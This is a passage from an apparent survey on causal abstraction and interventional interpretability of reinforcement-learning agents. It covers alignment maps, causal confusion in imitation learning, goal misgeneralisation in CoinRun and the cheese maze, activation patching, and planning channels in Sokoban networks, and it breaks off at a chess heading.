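Researchers disagree about what else to require. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives a series of increasingly strict definitions, partly because under the original one, a convenient choice of probabilities can hide differences between the two models. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even if two models agree under all matching interventions, this doesn't show where the detailed model represents each variable of the simple one. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore assigns each simple variable a separate group of detailed variables. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) says the debate has relied on intuitions about which models should count as abstractions, and suggests asking instead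 whether the simple model still makes valid predictions about interventions.

Few simple models fit perfectly, so *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* measures the average mismatch over a chosen distribution of interventions, and the result can depend on that choice. For example, policy G goes right whenever the left half of the image is dark. Suppose we explain it as going right when there are more bright pixels on the right than on the left. This explanation is never wrong if the interventions are the four real images, but it is wrong for three images (0000, 1011 and 0111) if they are all sixteen possible images.

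### Is the condition too easy to meet?

In trained networks, single units rarely match the variables of a simple algorithm. Researchers therefore use an invertible function, called an alignment map, to recombine a layer's activations, and then assign the results to variables. Geiger and colleagues report that, in earlier work on the matching task, the algorithm did not fit a trained network unit by unit but did fit after a rotation of the activations.

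How complicated may the map be? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. They need five assumptions, which they consider reasonable:

- The possible inputs are countable.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has activations that would lead to each possible output.
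- The network is large enough to accommodate the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is especially important. If a layer still contains all the information about the input, a sufficiently complicated map can rearrange its activations so that each swap has the effect the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues describe this as an extreme form of overfitting.

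The problem also appears in experiments, which measured how often a network's output after a swap matched the algorithm's prediction. On the matching task, rotations gave much worse results in the third layer of a trained network than in the earlier ones, which could suggest that the network had finished using the variables by then. A more flexible map gave nearly perfect results in every layer. The most flexible map achieved over 80% even on a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

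The second task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Flexible maps matched this algorithm perfectly to language models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, so the algorithm must come from the map.

One algorithm for the matching task, which copies the first object and does everything else in one step, stayed at about 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Accuracy was low in another experiment, where Sutter and colleagues trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. The proof shows that a map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs.

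Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They compare the theorem to old arguments in philosophy that almost any physical object implements almost any computation if one is free to choose the mapping. A complicated map still shows how to control the network as the algorithm predicts, so they are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm. But a true claim of this sort may explain very little. People usually want an explanation that also predicts what a system will do on new inputs or after more training, which requires a map that reflects how the system works.

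This response seems right, but accepting it means conceding the main point, that the consistency condition alone can't identify the variables a network uses. The map's success on inputs that weren't used to fit it is better evidence, and the same kind of evidence would favour "the coin is on the left" over a list of images.

Restricting the map to linear functions reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are less flexible, but they failed to find meaningful variables in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

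Swapping activations can also put a network into states that it never reaches by itself, which is the internal equivalent of showing the strip agent an image with two coins. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. If the natural activations fill a disc of radius r, then combining the first coordinate of the point (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. They found that three common methods produce such departures. Some are harmless because the difference doesn't affect later layers. Others may activate pathways that are normally inactive, and the output can then match the prediction for the wrong reason.

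A feature of the image is less prone to these problems if it can be defined in advance. To test whether the side the coin is on explains the action, an experimenter decides that 0100 counts as "left" before running the policy, and so can't adjust that definition afterward if the agent goes right.

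## Which features of the environment does an agent act on?

The most direct way to test whether the coin's side affects an agent is to move the coin. The environment then renders the new image, so the analyst doesn't have to edit pixels or look inside the network. Déletang and colleagues based a general method on tests like this. An analyst watches a trained agent, guesses which facts about its surroundings drive its behaviour, and writes a small causal model of those facts and the agent's choice. The analyst then runs the frozen agent many times with one fact set by hand, and estimates the model's probabilities from the results.

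### The pill and the floor

In the simplest example, a reward pill lies at one end of the crossbar of a T-shaped maze. Déletang and colleagues trained agent A only in mazes where the floor was sand when the pill was on the left and grass when it was on the right. They trained agent B in all four combinations of floor and pill position. The agents behave alike in the two kinds of maze they both trained in, and each goes left with probability 0.996 when the pill is on the left.

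Let R be the pill's side, F the floor and T the end that the agent reaches. The probability of going left when the pill happens to be on the left is

P(T = left | R = left) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f | R = left)

If an experimenter puts the pill on the left, the probability is given by the adjustment formula:

P(T = left | do(R = left)) = Σ_f P(T = left | F = f, R = left) · P(F = f)

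The two differ only in how much weight each floor gets. Seeing the pill on the left tells us that the floor is sand, but if we put the pill there ourselves, we learn nothing about the floor, so sand and grass each keep their usual weight of about ½.

For agent A on sand with the pill on the left, the probability of going left is 0.996. Déletang and colleagues did not publish the figure for grass with the pill on the left. If A simply follows the floor, it should match the figure for grass with the pill on the right, which is 1 − 0.987 = 0.013. The formula then gives

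½ × 0.996 + ½ × 0.013 ≈ 0.50

The reported value is 0.536. For agent B, which goes to the pill on either floor, both probabilities are about 0.996, so their average matches the reported 0.996.

The pill doesn't seem to explain why A's figure is slightly above 0.50. With the pill set on the right, A still went left with probability 1 − 0.473 = 0.527, so sand was probably a little more common than grass in the sample. Subtracting the probabilities this way gives each variable's effect on going left.

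| Change | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pill moved from right to left | 0.009 | 0.992 |
| Floor changed from grass to sand | 0.983 | 0.012 |

The published results pair grass with left, which contradicts the description of the maze. The table above follows the description, on the assumption that the floor labels in the results are swapped.

The adjustment formula doesn't work with every third variable, and *DSAP* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual conditions. The third variable must not be an effect of the variable being set, and it must block every back-door path, meaning any route from the variable being set to the outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the variable being set. In the maze, the only such path goes from the pill back to whatever made the pill and floor match, and then through the floor to the agent's choice, so adjusting for the floor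 blocks it.

The formula also requires a number for what the agent does on grass with the pill on the left. That combination never occurs in the ordinary mazes, so just watching agent A couldn't have supplied the number. The formula can replace an experiment when every combination sometimes occurs without intervention, but here Déletang and colleagues had to move the pill.

### The same reward in other places

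An agent may respond to the reward in one part of the environment and not in another. In a second experiment, two agents had to collect a reward in a square room. Agent A trained with the reward anywhere in the room, and agent B with the reward only in the southern quarter. Déletang and colleagues then moved the reward around in 1,000 runs. Agent A collected it at least 98.5% of the time in every quarter. Agent B collected it 98.6% of the time in the south, 71.1% in the west, 50.7% in the east and 23.0% in the north.

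They note that B did worse the further the reward was from the south. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because the east and west are equally far away. The experiment also recorded only whether the agent collected the reward, so it shows where B fails but not what it does instead. B might head south regardless and sometimes come across the reward on the way, or it might head for the reward and get stuck in unfamiliar places. The reward's position has little effect on B's actions in the first case and a large effect in the second.

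### An effect along one path

A variable can affect an outcome by several routes, and a path-specific effect is the part of its effect that runs along one of them. Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with a reward behind a door that starts open or closed, and a key the agent can pick up to open it. Agent A trained with both open and closed doors, while Agent B trained only with closed doors and always fetches the key. The agents reached the reward with probabilities of 0.977 and 0.991, so their success doesn't show whether they respond to whether the door is open.

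Having the key makes agent A much more likely to reach the reward. When the experimenters controlled whether A had the key, the probability of reaching the reward was 0.979 with it and 0.497 without it. Merely watching A is misleading, because it reached the reward slightly less often when it had taken the key (0.974) than when it hadn't (0.989). This is because A almost never leaves the key behind unless the door is open, and an open door makes the reward easy to reach.

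A closed door affects the reward in two ways. It blocks the agent's path, and it may cause the agent to fetch the key. To isolate the second route, Déletang and colleagues calculated

f(door) = Σ_k P(reward | do(key = k)) · P(key = k | do(door))

Agent A took the key with probability 0.998 when the door was closed and 0.513 when it was open, so

f(closed) = 0.979 × 0.998 + 0.497 × 0.002 ≈ 0.978

f(open) = 0.979 × 0.513 + 0.497 × 0.487 ≈ 0.744

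The effect along the path from door to key to reward is the difference, 0.2338 before rounding. For agent B, this effect is only 0.0014, because B takes the key almost every time regardless of the door's state.

The effect is also the product of two links:

(0.998 − 0.513) × (0.979 − 0.497) ≈ 0.234

Only the first link, 0.485, describes how the policy responds to the door, since the second mostly describes how doors and keys work. The calculation also averages the key's usefulness over open and closed doors, although a key presumably makes no difference when the door is already open. If so, the effect through the key would be about 0.47 when the door is closed and zero when it is open. The 0.2338 therefore shows that agent A uses this path, but its size means little unless we know how often the door is closed.

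### Learning the wrong cue from an expert

Agent A in the maze learned to follow the floor because its training never penalised it for doing so. Researchers have studied similar errors in imitation learning, where a program learns to act by copying an expert. In behavioural cloning, the simplest version, a network learns to predict the expert's action from what the expert observed.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive by imitating an expert, from images that include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. It could learn to brake for pedestrians or to brake whenever the light is on. Suppose the expert alternates between braking for 50 frames and not braking for 50, and the light shows what the driver did one frame earlier. Copying the light then predicts 98 of every 100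 actions correctly. But on the road this policy never starts to brake, because the light comes on only after it has braked. A network trained on images without the dashboard would have had to learn to brake for pedestrians.

The light predicts braking because both depend on a confounder, the situation and the driver's action a moment earlier. These determine whether the light is on now, and they affect whether the expert brakes now, since a pedestrian in one frame is usually still there in the next. De Haan and colleagues call the resulting error causal misidentification, and later papers mostly call it causal confusion. The error is about the expert, whose braking the light does not cause. The light does cause the cloned policy to brake, as switching it on by hand would show.

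De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the input. In the games, it appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen. Networks given this input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network given the number predicted the expert's actions on new demonstrations more accurately but scored lower when it played.

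They also cite earlier results from a driving simulator, where one network saw the car's recent path and an otherwise identical one did not.

| Measure | With recent path | Without |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction error on new demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The collision counts varied widely (the reported spreads are 5.72 and 2.55), and nobody intervened to check which part of the path the network was using. Still, one would expect this combination of better prediction and much worse driving from a policy that largely repeats its last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes such repetition as a widespread form of causal confusion, and points out that de Haan and colleagues had added the misleading variable to their own tasks by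 hand.

To fix this, they intervened on the inputs. They trained one network to act with any subset of its input variables hidden, tested it with different subsets hidden, and chose the one that earned the most reward. On the two control tasks, this correctly removed the previous action from the inputs within tens of episodes. Single pixels would have been useless as variables for the Atari games, so another network first compressed each frame into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong, randomly changing the numbers that the method excluded altered the digit in the corner but left the ball and paddles in place.

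Agents trained by imitation can still learn to act on misleading inputs. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) finds such inputs by changing the state in which an episode starts, without further questions to the expert, but its experiments covered only two simple control tasks. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl may learn to locate the cup by looking at the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look during demonstrations to steer the network towards the relevant parts of the image.

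### The coin at the end of the level

Reinforcement learning should make the brake-light error less likely, because the agent acts for itself during training. If it waited for the light before braking, it would crash and lose reward. But it can still rely on the wrong cue when two cues always occur together, like the floor and the pill, because nothing it does can separate them.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a platform game whose levels are generated by a program. The agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

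They call this goal misgeneralisation, where the agent remains competent in a new environment but uses its competence for something other than the reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or dies. To make the distinction precise, they ask whether the agent's path is more probable if it is pursuing some reward or if it is following an arbitrary policy. In a small grid world, this comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading to the reward's old location was pursuing a goal, and 0.0674 for an agent that had memorised a route and lost its way. The calculation is intractable in a game like CoinRun, so there the researchers judged from where the agent went.

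Moving the coin shows that its position matters little, but doesn't show what the agent responds to instead. It might be running to the right or running to the wall. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through every time, which is strong evidence that it was running to the right.

The value network, which predicts future reward and helps train the policy, responded differently. Across 950 images, its predictions were highest at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. With the permeable wall, the predictions peaked just before the agent passed through. Using the value network to explain the policy would therefore have given the wrong answer.

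The coin may have had some effect, since the agent missed it less often than a baseline for a policy that couldn't see coins. But *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same problem, warns that doing somewhat better than expected may only mean that an agent has learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck.

Langosco and colleagues separated colour from shape by training an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offering it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour usually outweighed shape. In another maze, the agent earned reward by opening chests with keys, and training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys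 it was carrying. This is good evidence that it was responding to how a key looked, regardless of what the key was for.

These errors depend heavily on the training levels. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of levels greatly reduced how often the agent ran past it. In a replication described in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. In the 2023 paper, an agent that continued learning on levels with the coin moved, without being told where the reward was, reportedly did pursue the coin. Some variation in the coin's position seems to be enough to reduce these errors, because "go right" and "go to the coin" then earn different rewards.

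### Making a familiar game easier

The experiments so far changed one variable and looked at one choice, but more recent tests change many things in many games and record the score. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, altered Atari games by overwriting the console's memory while the game ran. They mostly made the games easier, because a lower score on a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty. They tested agents on 32 variations of 17 games without retraining them. The table gives typical scores for agents trained with two algorithms, PPO and IMPALA, before and after some of the changes.

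| Change | PPO | IMPALA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong: opponent stands still while the ball approaches the agent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: agent's boxer coloured red | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout: all bricks red | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway: all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |

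The collapse in Pong fits other evidence that such agents track the ball by watching the opponent's paddle. In Breakout, the PPO agent coped with red bricks but not with a red paddle and ball, so its play depended much more on how the paddle and ball looked than on how the bricks looked. The DQN agent also coped with red bricks (123 before and 144 after), unlike some of the DQN agents whose bricks Beylier and colleagues recoloured, so the same change can affect agents trained with the same algorithm differently.

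A drop in score is harder to interpret than a change of direction in a maze. In Kangaroo, punching monkeys earns points, so removing them removes a source of reward. The score of zero is still surprising, since the agent could have walked safely to its joey, but it doesn't show which missing object changed the agent's behavior. The Freeway results are even less clear. In a variant that stops the cars at the edge, PPO's score rose from 31 to 39, while IMPALA's fell from 33 to 11. Whether the cars move therefore can't explain the results by itself, and where they stop seems to matter too.

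Blüml and colleagues also had about 130 people each play one of 15 games and then a variation of it. Average scores rose in 13 of the games. This supports the claim that the variations are mostly easier for people, but the comparison with agents isn't quite fair, because people could learn during their fifteen minutes with the new version, while the agents' weights were frozen.

The newest tests use games that researchers have rewritten from scratch. *JAXtari* (2026) lets experimenters alter a game's state between any two steps and change features that they couldn't change through the console's memory, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and tested them on modified versions. Scores fell in most cases, including some where the game became simpler or only the appearance of its objects changed. A few scores rose.

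They acknowledge that some modifications change the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score needn't mean that an agent relied on a bad cue. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, rules and rewards separately. Recording the agent's actions would be even better for explaining its policy, because its score may stay the same when its behaviour changes completely, and a tiny change in behaviour at one critical moment may ruin its score.

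### When two cues agree in training

All these tests depend on the analyst guessing the right variable. Moving the pill shows that agent A isn't following the pill, but the analyst has to come up with the idea that it follows the floor. Déletang and colleagues admit that the floor was easy to spot in their maze, that finding hypotheses can take a lot of work, and that they don't know how to automate it. Pushing an agent to the opposite wall to test its memory has the same limitation.

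The tests also require a simulator, which apparently must match the agent's training environment very closely. Delfosse and colleagues report that an agent trained in one implementation of a game can't play properly in another because of small differences between the two. If the original program isn't available, the results of an experiment in a substitute may be due mostly to such differences.

Déletang and colleagues suggest a method that does not need a simulator. In their example, an unknown agent enters a room through the only open gate and picks up a red pill, leaving a green one. They estimated whether it would also have taken the red pill in an identical room behind the other gate. They trained one reference agent to collect red pills and another to collect green ones, assumed that the unknown agent was equally likely to be of either type, and calculated a probability of 0.992 that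 it would have taken the red pill. The probability is this high largely because they allowed only two types. An agent that goes to whichever pill is nearer could have produced the same single observation.

The hardest problem is that an altered environment may be off-distribution. Suppose an agent in the maze gives the floor twice the weight of the pill. Let f be 1 for sand and −1 for grass, and let r be 1 if the pill is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The agent goes left if

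2f + r > 0

In training, the sum is always 3 or −3, and both cues contribute to it. When the experimenter moves the pill, the sum becomes 1 or −1 and the agent follows the floor every time, as an agent that ignores the pill would. But on a bare concrete floor, where f = 0, this agent would go to the pill. Agent A's results fit both kinds of agent. They show that it follows the floor when the cues conflict, but not that the pill played no part in ordinary mazes. The same limit applies to the result for the agent that chose the yellow gem over the red line.

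One could test agent A on concrete, but this would be another unfamiliar environment. If A wandered, it might never have learned to use the pill, or the new floor might have disrupted what it had learned. The altered Atari games raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Stationary cars look like an easier version of moving ones to a person, but they may just be an unfamiliar pattern of pixels to the network.

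One reply is that the agent has the same weights in both environments, so its response to an altered maze must reveal something about its response to an ordinary one. That is true, but different parts of the network may determine its output in the two cases. The reply is most convincing when one simple description, such as "it moves right", correctly predicts the results of several different alterations, as it did for moved coins and permeable walls.

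The problem is much smaller when the variable already varied independently in training. Agent B trained with all four combinations of floor and pill, so moving the pill put it in a familiar kind of maze, and its response shows what it acts on in the mazes it trained on. Agent A in the key experiment had likewise met both open and closed doors. But agent A in the grass and sand maze had only seen the two cues together, so any maze that separates them is new to it.

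## Which variables inside the network carry the decision?

To test whether agent A responds to the pill in ordinary mazes, a researcher with access to the network's internals can find activations that vary with the pill's position and change those instead of the maze. Finding them is usually easier than showing that the action depends on them.

### Reading a variable and overwriting it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as the side of the coin, from a network's activations. They run the frozen policy on many observations, save one layer's activations g for each, and label each record with the quantity's value. They train the probe on some of the records and test it on the rest. Most probes are linear, meaning that each possible answer k has a list of weights wₖ, and the probe gives the answer with the highest score wₖ · g.

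A powerful probe, like a flexible alignment map, could work out which side the coin is on even if the network never computes it, so researchers keep probes simple. They also compare the results with those of probes trained on the raw observation or on the activations of a network with random weights.

Even an accurate probe shows only that an activation contains the information. Suppose the strip network has a second activation, q, which it computes by the same formula as h but never uses. A probe can read the coin's side from q without error, but overwriting q has no effect on the action.

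Activation patching, also called resampling, tests whether the network uses a variable:

1. Run the policy on one observation and record its action, or the scores it gives to the actions.
2. Run it on a second observation, the donor, in which the quantity of interest is different, and save the activations.
3. Run it on the first observation again, but replace the activations at one place with the saved ones and let the later layers continue as usual.
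4. Compare the result with the first run.

In this example, the first image is 0100 and the donor is 0010. Patching h changes it from −1 to +1, and the agent goes right. Patching q also changes it from −1 to +1, but the agent still goes left. A third image, 1000, serves as a control because it differs from 0100 but has the coin on the same side. Patching h from 1000 changes nothing, as expected if h carries only the side. A related method, ablation, sets activations to a fixed value, such as zero, instead of using values from a donor.

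It can matter which run receives the patch. Suppose a network has two copies of h and goes right if either is positive. Putting one positive copy into a run that would go left makes the agent go right. Taking one positive copy out of a run that would go right does nothing, because the other copy remains. The first test shows that a positive copy is sufficient, and the second that neither copy is necessary. For tests that restore the original behaviour, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* defines the recovery as

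(score after patching − score in the altered run) / (score in the original run − score in the altered run)

It is 0 if the patch restores nothing and 1 if it restores everything.

### The cheese in the maze

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to a network that Langosco and colleagues trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. The network has 3.5 million weights and receives a 64 × 64 colour image. In training, the cheese always lay within the 5 × 5 squares at the top right. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner, another case of goal misgeneralisation.

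The researchers first tried to predict whether the agent would reach the cheese or go to the corner. They used about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. For each maze, they measured the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. A simple statistical model based on these three features was right 82.4% of the time on mazes not used to fit it. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, so the model made a little over a third fewer errors.

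Straight-line distance to the cheese still helped to predict the agent's choice after controlling for the number of steps. This suggests that the agent responds to both how close the cheese looks and how long the path is. But this is only a correlation, and testing whether it is causal would require mazes in which one distance changes and the other doesn't.

Next, they looked at a layer about halfway through the network. It has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. In pictures of these grids, they found 11 channels with high values where the cheese was. They then patched all 11 from other mazes and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, it changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the donor maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

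If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the second figure should have been close to zero. Mini and colleagues infer that the channels also carry a little other information, but the mismatch between the patched channels and the rest of the network could also have disturbed some decisions. Either way, the same-place donors are a valuable control because they show how much of the 40% would have happened anyway.

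The gap between the two figures is too large to be an accident of sampling. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* uses a standard bound for such results. With n independent tests, the measured rate lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

of the true rate with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For 200 mazes and δ = 0.05, this is 0.096, so the true rates should be about 30% to 50% and 1% to 21%. The bound applies only if the researchers fix the number of tests in advance. The paper warns that they often watch the results come in and stop when the evidence looks strong enough, which calls for wider intervals.

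It is less clear whether 40% is a large effect. Even moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the best action, since the agent might head for the corner either way, or the cheese's old and new positions might lie in the same direction. The 11 channels could therefore carry most of the cheese's influence on the decision or only a modest share.

Mini and colleagues also tried to steer the agent by setting one activation in one channel to +5.5, a large positive value. The agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Steering it was harder for some locations, especially those far from the route to the top-right corner.

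To measure this, they removed the cheese and calculated the probability that the agent would walk directly to each square. They took the geometric mean over the steps so that long paths wouldn't count against a method. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average was 0.647 with one edited channel and 0.695 with all 11. The difference compounds with each step, so on a ten-step path the probabilities of completing the whole walk are about 1.3% and 2.6%.

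Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has other cheese-tracking routes that they hadn't found. That is plausible, but the edits may also have worked less well because they set only a single high value in each channel, while real cheese produces a pattern of values across the channels. Copying the full pattern from a run with cheese on the target square would help to separate the two explanations.

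Another edit used a "cheese vector", the difference between the layer's activations with and without cheese when the agent is at its starting position. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to go to the cheese in 100 mazes, but adding it made no difference. The arithmetic suggests why. At the starting position,

A(cheese) − [A(cheese) − A(no cheese)] = A(no cheese)

where A is the whole layer, so the later layers receive exactly what they would receive if there were no cheese. The more informative finding is that the same vector keeps working after the agent has moved, and that a vector from one maze can work in another. Adding the vector gives 2A(cheese) − A(no cheese), which needn't match any maze at all.

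### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a Sokoban agent with a recurrent network, which runs its three recurrent layers three times before each move. The agent's input is symbolic, with seven numbers for each of the 64 squares, so it doesn't have to find boxes and walls among pixels. The study therefore shows how a network gets from objects to an action, but can't show how it gets from an image to objects.

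Bush and colleagues looked for two variables at each square of the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either variable can also be "never". Both depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could label the squares only after an episode ended.

Sokoban is deterministic. If the policy is also deterministic, the board and the agent's memory already determine every later move, and a sufficiently powerful classifier could compute the agent's plan instead of reading it from the activations. Bush and colleagues guarded against this by using linear probes with only 160 weights, which read the 32 activations at a single square. They also trained baseline probes on the raw observation, and the probes that read the activations did far better.

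Giving the probes the surrounding 3 × 3 squares as input helped the baseline considerably but the others hardly at all. The network therefore seems to store the plan for each square at that square.

To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for a suitable direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They made 200 levels for each variable by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. For comparison, they repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

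| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors worked surprisingly often, though for the agent's route their success varied between sets of vectors, with standard deviations above 30 points. Only two routes were available, so almost any disturbance of the short one may send the agent along the other. The probe vectors did better in every layer, so the plans clearly influence the agent, but their 56.2% success rate for boxes in the first layer is less impressive given that random vectors reached 31.5%.

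Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each level. This gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation on an unchanged board, and over these rounds the probes became better at predicting the agent's later moves. The plan can therefore improve while the observation stays constant. For this agent, the plan is part of the memory m in a = π(o, m), so an explanation based only on the current board omits it.

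### A plan that is easy to read but hardly used

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained the same kind of network on small images with one pixel per square. Where Bush and colleagues added a fixed vector, they made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's score to a chosen level α:

g′ = g + w · max(0, α − w · g) / ‖w‖²

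They then counted how often the agent's behaviour changed accordingly. In the last column of the table, an intervention counts as successful if it worked for any of the three alternative directions without getting a box stuck in an obvious way.

| What the probe reads | Prediction score (F1) | Average effect | Best-case effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
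| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box to move | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target to fill | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the agent's direction predicts fairly well, but changing what it reads changed the agent's behaviour only about once in 14 attempts. The probe for the next box predicts slightly better, but changing what it reads has even less effect.

Bush and colleagues had succeeded over 90% of the time with a very similar variable, but their test was easier. They changed the activations at several squares, repeated most of the changes at every step, and used levels designed around two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues changed only the activations at the current square, on difficult levels. They suspect that the activations at other squares still contained the old plan, and report that the agent usually returned to a better plan once they stopped intervening.

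In a follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the network's individual channels and weights. They inspected all 96 channels in the three recurrent layers by hand and identified 59 "path channels", most of which represent a single direction of movement. A high value at a square in a "right" channel for boxes means that the agent will push a box right from that square.

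To test these labels, they erased what the channels had stored at the previous step and let the network recompute the channels from the current observation. Erasing the 59 path channels cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 random path channels, and this cut the proportion by 41.3%.

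Changing the path channels directly also gave more control over the agent's movements than changing the probes' readings, with a success rate of 53.2% compared with 20.7%. For boxes, the rates were 86.3% and 82.5%, a difference within the margin of error. The 2025 paper attributes the weakness of the probes to channels that merely correlate with the plan. According to the paper, even the agent-movement channels have a limited effect because they matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

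The strip shows how correlated channels can make an intervention fail. Because h and q always agree, a probe that computes 0.1h + 0.9q identifies the coin's side perfectly. When the coin is on the left, both channels are −1. The smallest change that raises the probe's score to +1 moves q to about 1.20 but h only to −0.76. After this change, the probe indicates that the coin is on the right, but the agent still goes left.

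The highest success rate, 99.7%, came from channels that hold the next action just before the output. This is good evidence that the researchers labelled them correctly, but these channels explain little more than the statement "the policy goes left for this image" does. The path channels explain more because they are further from the action and connect it to the boxes and targets.

The 2025 paper also traces how the network builds a plan. The first layers mark squares next to boxes and targets. The recurrent weights then extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

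Interventions on the weights support parts of this account. In a level with two equally good routes for a box, cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active. Multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards solve a 40 × 40 level.

This explanation is better than a list of predictive activations because it shows why the agent chose one route over another. The agent tends to choose the route that reaches a target first as the paths grow. That is usually the shorter route, but Taufeeque and colleagues could exploit this tendency to make the agent take the longer one. Most of the detail comes from a single trained network, with 21 channels that nobody could interpret, but they also found the main components in four other networks that they trained separately.

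### Blinding a CoinRun agent

Researchers can also test a feature by permanently removing it from the network. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) edited the weights of a CoinRun agent by hand so that it no longer detected certain hazards, then checked which hazards made the edited agents fail. Patching sets a variable's value in one run, whereas editing the weights changes the equation that computes it in every run. The pattern of failures makes the test convincing because an agent that has lost one feature should fail mainly where it needs that feature, while careless damage would probably make it worse at everything.

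They also found moments when the network detected something that wasn't in the image. These false detections explained errors in its predictions of future reward but were too brief to affect its behaviour. A feature can therefore influence a network's predictions without changing the agent's actions, much as Langosco and colleagues' value network differed from their policy.

### Future moves in a chess network

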